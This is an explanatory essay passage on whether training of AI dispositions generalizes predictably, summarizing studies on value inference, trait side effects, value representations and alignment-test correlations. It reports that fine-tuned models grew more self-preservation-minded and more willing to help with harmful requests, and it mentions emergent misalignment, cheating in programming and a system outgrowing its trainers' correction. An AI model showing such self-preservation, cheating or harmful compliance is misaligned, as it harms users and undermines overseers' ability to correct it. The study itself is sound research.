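Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one lesson. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used examples that always fitted exactly two. For instance, a user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that was fair and wrote informally. The researchers then swapped the styles, so that the assistant that avoided harm now wrote informally and the fair one formally, and asked a model which assistant the user would choose.

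The nine models chose the option with the same value only 30% of the time, and every one of them was below the 50% expected if they had followed the value and the style equally often. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised the figure only to 33%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The examples supported both answers equally well, so neither was a mistake. The models were also predicting someone else's choices and had not been trained on the examples. The test therefore measures how well models infer what a person values, which is a capability, and provides little evidence about the models' own dispositions. The newest of these models dates from April 2025. The experiment is still a useful warning for trainers, because raters who consistently reward honest answers may also be rewarding a formal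 tone without noticing.

### Can anyone predict what else will change?

Training that produces the intended disposition may also change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation and claiming to be sentient. They tried to strengthen one trait at a time in three models. They told the model to have the trait, showed it eight examples, or trained it with 50 examples or with rewards. Then they measured all 24 traits.

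On average, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of the changes were unwelcome. Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on a scale that spreads out very high and very low scores. Fine-tuning them to claim to be sentient increased their concern with self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, and training them to follow strict moral rules increased it by 0.57.

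Some of these changes had causes other than the trait the researchers chose. Training on examples meant to teach no particular trait also shifted the models. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards its state before post-training, whatever the researchers tried to teach it. Natural answers also show signs of several traits at once, so examples of cooperation may also contain some obedience.

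The researchers compared several methods for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the effects correctly.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the actual effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to have the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
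| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

The side effects are therefore fairly consistent from one model to another, but hard to predict without first trying the training on some model. They also depend on the method, since fine-tuning on examples and training with rewards had rather different side effects. Human psychology helps a little in predicting them. Spiteful people are often unkind in other ways, and something similar holds for the models. But going by human psychology, we would expect a more cooperative model to show more concern for its users, and these models showed less.

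Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, found a way to predict some effects of training before it happens. They took 66 values from Claude's constitution, trained four models on one value at a time, and used thousands of dilemmas to measure how the training affected the other values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05), but the similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied them predicted this better (0.45).

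That score is still well below 0.89, which Liu and colleagues calculated as the maximum for a method of this kind. It also means that developers who write a list of values can't tell from the wording which ones will change together, because two values that sound alike may be only weakly related in the model.

### Less far, or less predictably?

These experiments give little reason to think that dispositions spread less widely than capabilities. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code changed how a model talked about the future of humanity, and a little training in giving honest medical advice reduced cheating in programming. There is better evidence that a model's dispositions are harder to predict from one another than its capabilities are.

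Test scores also point to this difference. Models' scores on different capability benchmarks are strongly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's comparison. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many tests of alignment, the average correlation was only 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but it is too weak for developers to infer much from a single test.

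The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Epoch AI compared very weak models with very strong ones, while OpenAI's models were more alike. Capability training can also have unpredictable effects. The same mathematics training made one model better at planning and another worse. But developers can usually detect a lost skill from a drop in test scores, whereas an unwanted disposition may appear only with certain kinds of question, as with the models that misbehaved more when they answered in code.

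It is less clear whether this problem will grow as models improve. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment mainly in the more capable models they tested, but Domingues and colleagues found that the two newest models in their tests were the least affected.

None of the experiments reproduces the situation in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which a system becomes competent far beyond its training and has options that nobody could test safely. The feedback argument matters most there, because the system's own reasoning might keep improving its skills after its trainers could no longer correct its values. Good results on today's tests are therefore only weak evidence about such a system.
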